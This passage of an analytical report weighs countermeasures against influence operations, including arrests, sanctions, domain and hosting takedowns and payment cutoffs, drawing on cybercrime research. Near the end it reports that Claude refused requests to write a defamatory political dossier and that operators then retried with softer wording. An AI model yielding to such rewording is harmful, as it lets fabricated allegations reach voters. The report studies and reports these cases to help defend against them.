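Some of Politology's staff work abroad, where local police can reach them. In June 2025 Argentina's government announced that it had identified a network led by two Politology representatives. Angola arrested two operatives that August, and a court convicted them in July 2026. The Dominican Republic detained another Russian in September 2025. In February 2026 journalists began publishing the leaked files.

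Investigators obtained a second set of Politology's documents, which show how the company reacted. INPACT's *Breached* (2026) describes a security memo from March 2026 in which Politology blamed the leak for both the arrests and the publicity. Managers planned to split departments by task, restrict access to data and move to a new office. They told staff to remove names and other sensitive details before using AI models, and decided to run models on the company's own hardware.

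These measures probably slowed Politology down, and compartments make it harder for colleagues to help each other. Running its own models would also protect that part of the work from AI account bans. But the second leak also shows Politology expanding to new targets in Europe, the Middle East and India. The leak that exposed its staff and offices evidently worried Politology, but did not make it give up any region that INPACT mentions.

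The operation that OpenAI calls "Dark Clark" may show how such an organization adapts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes the operation, a Russian campaign in Latin America that used a bogus research institute called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center recruited local people who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing that they were working for Russians. OpenAI found evidence of links to Politology but did not firmly attribute the campaign to it.

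The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, but also produced fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation* (Lautman, 2026), they impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Some of their false claims spread so widely that officials had to deny them. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

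If Dark Clark does belong to Politology, its managers were operating in Argentina from Russia within about a year of Argentina exposing their representatives there. Unwitting local employees can't reveal much under questioning. But Peace Data hired unwitting writers in 2020, before the arrests, so the arrests may have had nothing to do with the decision to hire unwitting locals here.

Politics in Bolivia ended one of Politology's projects more decisively than any countermeasure. Its team there tried to rescue the reputation of President Luis Arce but failed. Arce has been in prison on corruption charges since December 2025, and Politology sent the team's seven agents elsewhere.

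Prison does not always deter the individuals either. Libya jailed the operative Maxim Shugaley in 2019 on suspicion of election interference. While he was in prison, Prigozhin financed a film that presented him as a national hero. Shugaley was free by the end of 2020, but Chad imprisoned him in September 2024. The SVR reportedly used one of its agents to secure his release two months later. The leaked files also contain recommendations for medals. Russian operatives who expect this kind of recognition and help have less to fear from arrest than the smugglers and dealers in the studies of criminal networks.

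### Sanctions on the Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency has never suffered anything like Prigozhin's fall. Russia's presidential administration finances and controls it, according to the Council of the EU, and Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff, approves its major foreign operations. The political consultant Ilya Gambashidze runs it. The Insider (2026), a Russian investigative outlet that obtained hacked correspondence between the agency and the Kremlin, traces the Doppelganger campaign to discussions between Kiriyenko and Gambashidze in spring 2022.

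Western governments have acted against successively more people around the agency, while its work has continued.

| Date | Measure | What the agency was doing in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The EU sanctions the agency | Running its campaigns against Ukraine and in Germany and France |
| March 2024 | The US sanctions the agency and Gambashidze | Interfering in the June elections to the European Parliament |
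| October and December 2024 | The UK sanctions the agency and Gambashidze; the EU sanctions Sofia Zakharova, a Kremlin official who oversees its work | Preparing for the 2026 elections in Hungary and Armenia |
| November 2026 | The EU sanctions 24 employees and lists the agency again | Too early to tell |

In May 2024, ten months after the first EU sanctions, OpenAI reported that it had banned four clusters of accounts that worked for Doppelganger. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2024) suggests that the clusters were separate functional teams, since each used different methods. One, for example, wrote short comments in five languages. Sanctions do not appear to have seriously interrupted an operation with that much division of labour.

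The agency also planned for the 2026 elections in Hungary and Armenia. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes a plan, reportedly endorsed by Putin, to keep Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, in power. Before the April vote, pro-Kremlin networks told Hungarians that Orbán's rival Péter Magyar would raise prices and drag the country into the war. In Armenia, which voted in June, one of the agency's consultants helped coordinate the disinformation, and the agency reported to the Kremlin about a website that attacked the country's leaders. False stories claimed that the prime minister was in poor health and that war with Russia was approaching.

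The Hungarian plan failed, but sanctions probably contributed little to that. A campaign can run exactly as its organizer intended and still not persuade enough voters. The sanctions had an effect if the agency would have done more, or done it better, without them. Nobody seems to have published a regular count of its output that could show a drop after any of the dates in the table. Meta saw a pause in Doppelganger's activity in early 2026, but sanctions are an unlikely cause because the latest ones then in force were more than a year old.

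The agency's methods show some signs of becoming more elaborate. The Insider found that the agency had created pseudo-expert organizations in Israel that were designed to look independent. Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* describes a leaked file, probably from the same agency, that lists a fake think tank and copies of Wikipedia built to outrank the original in search results. These may be better products than the crude cloned sites, or the agency may only be describing its work better to a client. Either way, platforms' removals of the old material are a more likely cause of the change than a frozen bank account in Europe.

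Gambashidze has kept his job, so the Kremlin has had little need to replace him. Even if he lost it, the Kremlin would have other organizations it could use. gnidaproject reads the recent leak as evidence that the presidential administration also coordinates with Storm-1516. The EEAS considered Storm-1516 the only operation it tracked that could enter genuine debates. If gnidaproject is right, the Kremlin might respond to the closure of the Social Design Agency by moving its budget to a more capable organization.

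The November listing is different because it names ordinary employees. A translator or designer may care more than Gambashidze about being able to visit the EU or later work for a foreign company, so sanctions on staff could make recruitment harder. The 2018 indictment of 13 people connected to the Internet Research Agency did not stop Prigozhin's organizations from hiring. But a single indictment is a weaker threat than a list that officials keep extending, and the November listing is only a few weeks old, so it is too early to judge its effect.

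### When exposure counts as success

Publicity about a campaign can also help its organizer. Political scientist Thomas Rid examined files leaked from the Social Design Agency in 2024. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay that autumn, *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, he argued that the agency had presented Western reports about Doppelganger to its client as evidence of success. He also argued that alarmed coverage gave the campaign much of the attention it received.

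Politology behaved similarly in Namibia. Before an election there, its operatives forged a letter from a British member of parliament to suggest that Britain was secretly paying an opposition party. When the British high commissioner denied this on national television, they reported the denial to their superiors as a success. INPACT found that Politology tended to exaggerate its results, and a contractor that exaggerates has good reason to collect headlines and denials.

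This complicates the idea that public exposure deters. A sanctions announcement that calls an agency one of the Kremlin's most dangerous propagandists could help its chief ask for more money. The agency's own figures are also nearly useless for judging whether a countermeasure worked, since staff have a strong incentive to report that the campaign is thriving.

Exposing the organization is different from exposing its messages. Politology's staff celebrated the denial in Namibia, but they treated the leak of their names, budgets and office address as a crisis and reorganized the company in response. The Social Design Agency seems to have learned less from its own leak. After the 2024 hack, someone sent Gambashidze questions that mentioned it, yet by 2026 outsiders had another batch of the agency's files.

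## Does taking away hosting, domains or platform access work better?

Western sanctions did not stop the Social Design Agency, but its work also depends on companies that Western governments can reach more easily than an office in Russia. The agency's Doppelganger campaign used American domain names and servers in European data centres. Cutting off access to such suppliers might stop a campaign without arresting its organizer, provided the organizer can't quickly find others.

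### What an operation rents

A fake news site needs a domain name, which its operators buy from a registrar, and a server, which they rent from a hosting company. The hosting company pays larger networks, called upstream providers, to connect it to the rest of the internet. Most hosting companies close a customer's account when they learn that the customer is breaking the law. Criminals like so-called bulletproof hosts because they ignore complaints.

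Operators can also hide the server that holds their material. Qurium, a Swedish group that protects independent media online, reports in *When Kehr meets VexTrio* that Doppelganger's visible servers were only a front for a hidden set. Closing the visible servers in such a setup leaves the content intact.

Other suppliers help bring readers to the site. Doppelganger used Keitaro, commercial software that redirects people who click a link, so its operators could post disposable addresses instead of the site's own. Some operations use apps that post to social media automatically through an API, the interface a platform offers to outside software.

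Many of these hosts also serve ordinary criminals. Qurium's *How Russia uses EU companies for propaganda* describes disinformation as another service they offer alongside phishing and other scams. Research on cybercrime takedowns therefore applies quite directly, and its quantitative evidence is better than that of any study of influence operations.

### Police action against attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, mostly to people with few technical skills. Like firms that sell influence, booters have clients, a reputation and a public shopfront. Their attacks, unlike influence, are easy to count, because researchers run decoy machines that log each attempt to use them in an attack.

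In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues used about three years of these logs, ending in April 2019. They modelled how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, then matched periods when the real number fell well below that to police actions and other events. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each fall by its length to give a rough total of the attacks prevented.

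| Event | Fall in attacks | Length of the fall | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: a British court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018: police seize the domain of Webstresser, the biggest booter, and arrest its alleged administrators in four countries | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
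| October 2018: a US court sentences one of the makers of Mirai, an attack tool | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Closing the HackForums section where customers found and compared booters prevented the most attacks. The forum's owner closed it after a phone call from an FBI agent, but by then police had arrested the alleged operators of vDOS, and attackers had knocked out sites such as Twitter and Netflix using Mirai, whose code had appeared on the forum three weeks before. By contrast, arresting the people behind Webstresser, the biggest booter, reduced attacks for about three weeks. Some smaller booters disappeared with it, probably because they had been reselling its attacks, but the market soon recovered.

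The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Attacks began to grow again in March, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Because the FBI seized domains and arrested people at the same time, Collier and colleagues could not tell whether the arrests had any additional effect.

The matching method would have linked some dips to police actions or court cases by chance, because there were many of both in those years. The Mirai result is especially doubtful because other events were disrupting the market that autumn. Court cases had no consistent effect overall. The differences between countries are more persuasive. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently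 in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI operation using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter was soon back on a new domain.

Police tried again on a larger scale four years later, in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then in business. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023. Britain's National Crime Agency also set up fake booters that warned visitors they were breaking the law. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the results using two sets of decoy machines, a security company's attack records and the booters' own published totals. Some of them had helped the police plan the operation, so they also had the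 logs of everyone who visited the seized domains.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters hit | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Fall in attacks | 20% to 40%, for at most about six weeks | No clear fall |

By the same rough measure, the first wave prevented between 1.2 and 2.4 weeks' worth of attacks, less than the 2018 operation, which involved 15 domains. This may be an overestimate, since attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. The operators also adapted in the second wave, typically getting a site running two hours after registering a new domain, down from eight, and relying less on American registrars.

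The booters that returned had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, but the number of attacks recovered. Two large booters that accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks survived both waves, and new small ones appeared. Vu and colleagues conclude that cutting supply may not be enough while demand remains.

Losing visitors is the effect least likely to carry over to propaganda sites. A booter's customers have to find its new address or follow the right chat channel, but readers of a fake news article usually arrive through a link in a post or advertisement, so the operators only need to change the link. The 23 booters that never came back were also probably the less committed ones, a group that doesn't include a Kremlin-funded contractor.

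### Forcing Kiwi Farms offline

Domain seizures remove one supplier at a time, but the harassment forum Kiwi Farms lost many suppliers within weeks. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a trans activist had committed murders, and police raided her home. She started a campaign on Twitter to persuade companies to stop serving the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it from denial-of-service attacks, gave in after 12 days. A Russian competitor took over but dropped the forum two days later. Other suppliers followed, including several of the roughly 15 largest networks that carry traffic for the whole internet.

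In *No Easy Way Out*, Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) collected all 10.1 million public posts on the forum, its Telegram messages and estimates of its web traffic. They compared the two months before Cloudflare's decision with the four months after it.

The disruption immediately drew more attention to the forum. Searches for it rose sevenfold, and visits to its sites rose by about half. As each domain failed, visitors moved to another, going through five backups in a few weeks. The forum went completely offline only twice, for about a week each in September and October. Its operators wrote their own software to filter out attacks and moved the site to a hosting company its owner had founded.

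By the end of the year the forum was running steadily, but with about half its former activity. About 87% of casual users had left, compared with half of the core members. These core members had made up 9% of users and written about 80% of the posts. Nearly 1,500 newcomers had joined, and for their first two weeks their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual. Activity on the forum's main rival did not change significantly, so a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain the drop.

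Uptime would be a misleading measure here, because the forum lost half its activity even though it was offline for only about 15 of the 120 days after Cloudflare's decision. The outages themselves mattered less than the users who didn't come back. Influence operations that build communities, such as groups on Telegram, could lose people in the same way, but Doppelganger's sites have no community.

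The campaign also faded while the forum was still running. Tweets supporting the campaign peaked at nearly 900 in a day and had almost stopped within about a month. The activist announced that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on to the next campaign. But suppliers kept causing trouble for the forum, and by the summer of 2023 it was operating mainly on the dark web.

Vu, Hutchings and Anderson conclude that court orders against one supplier after another are unlikely to work unless someone also arrests or deters the people who maintain the site. This is a strong argument for going after organizers, but they could not test it, because nobody arrested the forum's owner. He was unusually stubborn and could do most of the technical work himself. An employee paid to run cloned newspapers might give up sooner, but the employer can hire a replacement.

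### Doppelganger's domains and hosts

On 4 September 2024 the US government announced that it was seizing 32 Doppelganger domains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation* explains the legal basis. The United States had already sanctioned the Social Design Agency, so the agency's use of American domain names was illegal, and paying for them counted as money laundering. Some of the domains also copied the names of real newspapers, which broke trademark law. Without the sanctions, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against the sites that did not imitate anyone. The department also says the campaign used AI to produce false stories and some of its advertisements.

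The US government's seizure of Doppelganger's domains had almost no effect on the campaign's output. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identified 12 replacement sites, nearly all online within a day. The new sites had the same names as the seized ones but different endings, such as .cc instead of .com, and the operators had registered some of them seconds apart.

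DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, counted the articles in the sites' own indexes and found that the sites kept publishing at the same pace after the seizures. The old articles had moved to the replacement sites too, including more than 31,000 on a site called Reliable Recent News. The replacements kept the same Google Analytics accounts, which made them easy to identify. All but one used the American company Namecheap, so the US government could presumably have seized most of them again, but they were still online a month later.

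This evidence covers only part of the campaign. DFRLab found 12 replacements for 32 domains, and the ones it names are the campaign's own brands, not copies of real newspapers. The operators may have abandoned the copies or replaced them under names that are harder to trace.

Doppelganger had already lost some of its hosts that summer because of journalists' reporting. In July 2024 the German newsroom CORRECTIV and Qurium published an investigation of the companies that kept the campaign running. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024), in *Inside Doppelganger*, traced part of the infrastructure to European companies, and Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) describes newly created Russian providers operating inside some of Europe's largest data centres.

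The suppliers acted without a court order. The Record's *Investigation prompts European hosting companies to suspend accounts linked to Russian disinfo* reports that Germany's Hetzner and Lithuania's Hostinger closed accounts. The Estonian maker of Keitaro revoked the licences Doppelganger had been using and said it had not known about the customer. Several upstream providers cut off the more suspicious hosts, according to Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs*. In November, CORRECTIV (2024) announced in the headline of a follow-up that its investigations had stopped the campaign.

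That claim is hard to reconcile with DFRLab's counts, which show steady output from the start of 2024 to the end of September, well after the first hosts had withdrawn. The campaign may have stopped later that autumn, as more suppliers left. But Meta was seeing daily Doppelganger activity on its platforms again by January 2026, so any halt lasted 14 months at most and may have been much shorter. The investigation did force the operators to spend time and money rebuilding much of their infrastructure. It was probably still a better use of resources than the federal prosecution, since a few reporters and technicians achieved at least as much.

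### Sanctions on hosting firms

Hosts that ignore complaints will also ignore journalists, so governments have begun to sanction some of them. In 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries, and the United States sanctioned Aeza, a St Petersburg company that Qurium had described as the hub of Doppelganger's infrastructure.

Stark and Aeza both had customers well beyond propaganda. Krebs on Security (2024) reported a security firm's finding that many of Stark's internet addresses served only FIN7, a criminal group that steals from companies. The Record's *Russian disinformation network's infrastructure is spread across Europe, report says* states that Aeza usually found its clients on the dark web and probably hosted two families of malware. Some of the European companies in Qurium's investigation were open or hidden branches of Aeza.

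A hosting firm can transfer its assets to other companies while its machines keep running. Stark reportedly moved its servers and IP addresses to newly created companies around the time the EU sanctioned it, and Aeza reportedly moved many of its IP addresses to another firm within weeks of being sanctioned. If customers kept the same machines, they may hardly have noticed. VSquare, an investigative outlet covering central Europe, reported that Aeza was still operating in the EU despite the sanctions.

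Russian police had also arrested Aeza's co-founder, Arseny Penzev, in the spring of 2025 after raiding the company's St Petersburg office. Aeza got into trouble over BlackSprut, a large Russian drug market, which Aeza said had been a reseller's client. The firm survived both the arrest and a listing by the US Treasury, at least for a time. As with Prigozhin, only the Russian authorities were in a position to make the arrest.

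Police can do more when they can reach the servers. UNITED24 Media, citing Bloomberg, reports that Dutch police seized 800 servers in an action against a pro-Russian group that carries out denial-of-service attacks. But European investigators had taken down 100 of the group's servers in an earlier operation, and the group carried on with the help of rogue hosting providers.

How well domain seizures work also depends on the registrar. After the FBI seized the domains of BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data, the administrator asked the Hong Kong registrar to return them. According to heise online's *BreachForums*, the registrar did so within hours and apparently also locked the FBI out of its account.

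### Apps that post to Twitter

Platforms also control a service that influence operations can use, the API. Anyone who wanted to post automatically on Twitter had to register an app, and each tweet carried the name of the app that sent it. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used these labels to study 43 influence operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They excluded hobby projects and very popular apps, which left 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and 21 million tweets. They then grouped apps that had similar names or the same users, and accounts that used the same apps.

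The clearest finding concerns Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had five apps that shared just 12 accounts and only retweeted, mixing real newspapers with fake local ones such as "Today Pittsburgh". Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, which strongly suggests that one person or program controlled all four. Other operators gave their apps names that resembled those of Twitter's own apps or other companies' well-known tools. One copied the name Tweetbot but replaced a Latin "O" with an identical-looking Greek letter.

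The finding most relevant to suppliers is much weaker. Pote and colleagues found 48 apps, each named "erased" plus a number, used by 1,453 accounts in about a dozen campaigns from Serbia to Venezuela. They think the campaigns were probably renting the same service. If so, Twitter could have disrupted many unrelated operations by banning one supplier. But "erased" might also be a label that Twitter put on apps that someone had deleted, in which case the shared name would not be evidence of a common owner. The accounts also did not post in sync with each other. Pote and colleagues could not check whether the apps had a common owner because the apps no longer exist.

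They also tested whether app data helps to find fake accounts, using 26 campaigns for which they had ordinary accounts to compare. In the median campaign, their method rated an account from the operation as more suspicious than an ordinary one 56% of the time without app data and 64% of the time with it, while guessing would give 50%. App data improved the results in every campaign except Cuba's, but the method was still wrong more than a third of the time, so it can only suggest where investigators should look.

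X has since removed the app labels from its data and made API access very expensive for researchers, so nobody outside the company can repeat the study on current operations. The higher price may also have deterred some operators, though one with a state budget can presumably afford it, or can control accounts through an ordinary web browser instead. X still knows which app sends each post, so it could cut off every account using an app at once. Pote and colleagues note that an app's permissions can remain active even after the platform suspends the account that granted them.

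### Which suppliers are scarce?

Disrupting a supplier is worthwhile if few others can do the same job and those few are unwilling to. Domain registrars fall far short of these conditions. Ordinary hosts do too, because there are thousands of them and an operator can open an account under a false name. There are fewer bulletproof hosts, but they can apparently rebrand.

Acting at the wholesale level looks more promising. After the December 2022 seizures, computers that had been ordering attacks automatically kept contacting the seized booters, and logs kept by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues show that ten booters had supplied 97% of this automated trade. Hosts such as Aeza also depend on a few upstream networks to carry their traffic, and those networks have legitimate customers and reputations to protect. Kiwi Farms went offline for the second time when Zayo, one of the largest networks, refused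 to carry it. However, a carrier that cuts off a host also cuts off all of that host's innocent customers.

The people who manage an operation's servers may be harder to replace than its domains and easier to discourage than its owner. In a conference presentation of their booter study, Collier and colleagues recommended targeting these workers because they have some technical skill but do tedious, low-status work. Doppelganger must employ such people, and the EU's recent listing of the Social Design Agency's ordinary employees could reach some of them.

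A propaganda site needs less from its suppliers than a booter or a harassment forum does, because operators can copy its text and pictures to a new server in hours and few people attack it. It still needs a way to reach readers, which for most sites means Facebook, X, Telegram or a search engine. DFRLab found little sign that anyone on social media was sharing the 12 replacement sites, and X had suspended many of the accounts connected to them. The sites kept publishing at full speed after the seizure, but few people seem to have read them, probably more because of the account takedowns than the loss of 32 domains.

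## Does cutting off money and clients work better?

Doppelganger's operators could replace their seized domains within a day partly because the Kremlin was still paying them. Cutting off an operation's money would affect everything it buys, including staff, hosting, advertising and AI subscriptions. Money is therefore a better target than any single supplier, provided outsiders can block the payments and the funder can't send them another way.

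### Three sources of money

State budgets pay for the most persistent operations. Other governments can't cut off the Kremlin's budget, but they can sometimes intercept the money when it crosses a border. Politology, the network that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over after Prigozhin's death, reduced the risk of interception by spending mostly cash.

Local police can investigate commercial clients, such as political parties and companies. But they may be reluctant to do so if the client is a member of the government.

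Advertising and platform revenue is the easiest funding to cut because platforms and advertising networks decide whom they pay. In 2016, young people in the Macedonian town of Veles earned advertising income from invented stories about the US election, and they would have had little reason to continue without it. State-funded operations are more likely to buy advertising than to earn money from it, so cutting this revenue would hardly affect them.

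### How spammers lost their banks

The best evidence on cutting off money comes from email spam. Around 2010, much spam advertised prescription drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Businesses called affiliate programs ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery, and they typically paid spammers a commission of 30% to 50%.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this trade from the spam email to the delivery of the goods. They collected 969 million links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the programs behind the shops, and ordered goods. A customer's card payment passes through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. The researchers identified that bank for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

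Concentration alone did not make the banks a good target. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily switch to another. Levchenko and colleagues therefore also considered the cost of replacing each resource, including sales lost in the meantime.

| What the seller needs | Alternatives | Time and cost to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 registrars | Minutes, and often under $1 when bought in bulk |
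| Hosting | Thousands of providers | On demand, from about $30 a month |
| Account with a bank that accepts card payments | Few banks willing to take such customers | Days or weeks, and possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue |

A seller's bank withholds some revenue because it has to cover refunds if the seller disappears. Banks that accept risky customers commonly keep back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days. A shop that takes $500,000 a month (an invented figure) could therefore have $300,000 at stake when it loses its account.

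Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programs still used the same banks. Those that switched mostly chose others from the original 13, and only one new bank appeared.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, could test the idea because companies had begun to act on it. When a shop sold counterfeits of a company's products, the company would buy something from the shop and report the purchase to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. The researchers followed 40 programs for more than two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and had dates for about 170 complaints against more than 25 programs.

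The clearest effect was on pirated software. Four banks had handled the payments for 13 programs until a major software company began a sustained campaign of complaints in November 2011. The programs then spread across 11 new banks, and many more orders failed. The researchers concluded that the campaign had decimated card sales of counterfeit software. Over the whole study, 45% of the researchers' software orders and 32% of their pharmacy orders failed before payment. Complaints against the pharmacies were less careful and did less damage, although some programs closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment.

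When a Latvian bank acted alone in February 2011 and closed almost all of its accounts for online pharmacy programs, much of the business moved to other banks in Latvia, Mauritius and Georgia. The software campaign worked better because the company kept complaining as the programs changed banks.

The size of the effect is less certain. Another Latvian bank that served the software programs got caught up in a banking crisis at almost the same time. Some programs had also learned to recognize test purchases, so a refused order did not always mean a shop had lost its bank. McCoy (2016) later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Researchers also took part in the campaign. According to Krebs on Security (2012), they passed the results of their test purchases to an anti-counterfeiting group, and several companies used those results in complaints to Visa.

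The method also depended on the card networks' willingness to cooperate. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy, 2015) explains that trademark and copyright owners had failed to get a law or court ruling that would force payment companies to police counterfeiting. Instead, the networks accepted a voluntary agreement after pressure from the US executive branch. They might be much less willing to judge political content.

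The biggest difference between spam-advertised pharmacies and influence operations is who pays. A pharmacy needed thousands of strangers to pay by card, but an influence firm may need only one client, who can pay by bank transfer, cash or cryptocurrency. Investigators also can't identify the firm's bank by ordering a $50 product. The spam studies are strong evidence that cutting off payments can work, but weak evidence that it would work against influence operations.

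### Tenet Media

The fastest collapse of an influence operation after its money was cut off happened in the United States. On 4 September 2024, the day the government announced the Doppelganger seizures, prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with conspiracy to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work for foreign governments to register. Prosecutors accused them of secretly sending nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published political videos. Journalists quickly identified the company as Tenet Media.

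According to the indictment, the money passed through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius and made up nearly 90% of Tenet's bank deposits. About $8.7 million of it went to the production companies of three commentators, one of whom had a contract worth $400,000 a month. Prosecutors alleged that Tenet's founders knew their backers were Russian, but did not charge them. The commentators had been told about a fictitious wealthy European investor and said they were victims of the scheme.

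Tenet closed within days. YouTube removed its channel, and one of its commentators announced that the company was finished. The best-known commentators already had large audiences of their own and kept broadcasting to them.

Tenet was unusually vulnerable because almost all its income came from one secret source. But the scandal and the loss of its YouTube channel came at the same time, and either might have been enough to close it. RT also may not have lost much. Tenet's nearly 2,000 videos had about 16 million views on YouTube, or about 8,000 per video, at a cost of about 60 cents per view.

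The two RT employees were in Russia, beyond the reach of American courts, and RT could look for another company to fund. Outsiders can't rule out that it has, because such payments are secret. The charges are more likely to have deterred Americans than RT. A commentator who gets a generous offer from an unknown foreign investor now has good reason to check who the investor is.

### Paid posters in Moldova

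Moldovan courts convicted the businessman Ilan Șor over the theft of about $1 billion from the country's banks, and he now lives in Moscow as a fugitive. The United States sanctioned him in 2022, and the EU did the same in 2023, the year Moldova banned his party. According to Moldovan police, his network still sent $39 million to more than 130,000 Moldovans in autumn 2024, before a presidential election and a referendum on joining the EU.

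Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a Șor-linked network that paid people to post propaganda. The organizers offered her about $170 a month through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state-owned bank under Western sanctions, and taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT. The BBC found at least 90 TikTok accounts in the network, with more than 23 million views since January. Moldova has about 2.4 million people.

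These recruits were much easier to replace than Tenet's commentators. The largest Tenet contract would have paid for more than 2,300 of them at $170 a month each.

Sanctions on the bank did not stop the payments, because transfers within a Russian bank do not have to pass through a Western one. In the summer of 2025 the EU and the United States also sanctioned A7, a payments company that Șor had helped set up, but the network was still recruiting in September.

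Moldova could do more because the recruits and local organizers lived there. In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, an ally of Șor who governed the Gagauzia region, to seven years in prison for channelling Russian money to Șor's party. Officials also kept parties linked to Șor off the ballot. Six days before the vote, police searched about 250 places and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots, not over online posts. Telegram blocked channels linked to Șor in October 2024, but a year later organizers were still using it to recruit and train people.

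The governing pro-European party kept its majority, with about 50% of the vote. That doesn't show the measures worked, because nobody knows how many votes the network would have won without them. The sanctions on Șor failed to stop him from paying people over the following three years. The local arrests and bans probably did more, but they carried a risk that sanctions don't, because a government was removing its opponents' allies from an election.

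Russian state media also campaigned in Moldova, with separate funding. Anthropic found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, had used Claude to produce articles that appeared on Sputnik's Telegram channel and the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. The user also spread fabricated claims about President Maia Sandu before the vote. Arresting Șor's local organizers would not have affected this work.

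### A Turkish firm and a Malaysian election

Șor had his own political aims, whereas firms that sell influence as a service work for whoever pays. The most detailed recent case involves a platform that Anthropic disrupted in 2026. Anthropic linked it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, and says the company sold access to it.

The operators presented the platform as a defence against disinformation, but in their documents they advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". They used Claude to build tools that combined census data, election results and millions of voter records to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The tools searched for divisions over race, religion and royalty, which are among the most sensitive subjects in the country.

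The platform also controlled about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The site republished articles from Russian and Chinese state media as independent Malaysian reporting, and ran real Malaysian news stories, rewritten by Claude, under invented bylines. The operators produced dossiers of made-up allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused some requests, including after identifying one dossier as political defamation, and the operators then tried softer wording.

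A dashboard tracked the likes and views the fake accounts were generating. It showed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify its figures. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anthropic did not name a client, and the request doesn't prove that the prime minister or anyone around him ordered it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

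Anthropic closed the account and published domains, server addresses and fake account names that other companies could search for. It also named the firm, which is much more than most takedown reports do. On 11 September, the firm denied any involvement or knowledge, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). It said it was investigating whether someone, possibly a former associate, had misused its name or digital assets, and that it would file a criminal complaint. The Turkish trade registry lists two owners, each with half the company. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması* reports a different explanation, that the accusation rested on a similar company name. It is not clear whether both statements came from the same firm.

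Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026) reports that Malaysian politicians wanted to know who was behind the platform, who financed it and whose interests it served. The investigation fell to the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the national communications regulator. This is awkward because Anthropic had reported that the operators sought a contract with the regulator, though it found no evidence that they got one. The commission denied any involvement, according to Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026).

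On 23 November, more than ten weeks later, the deputy communications minister told parliament that the investigation had made no progress because the commission was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). She had given the same answer on 11 November.

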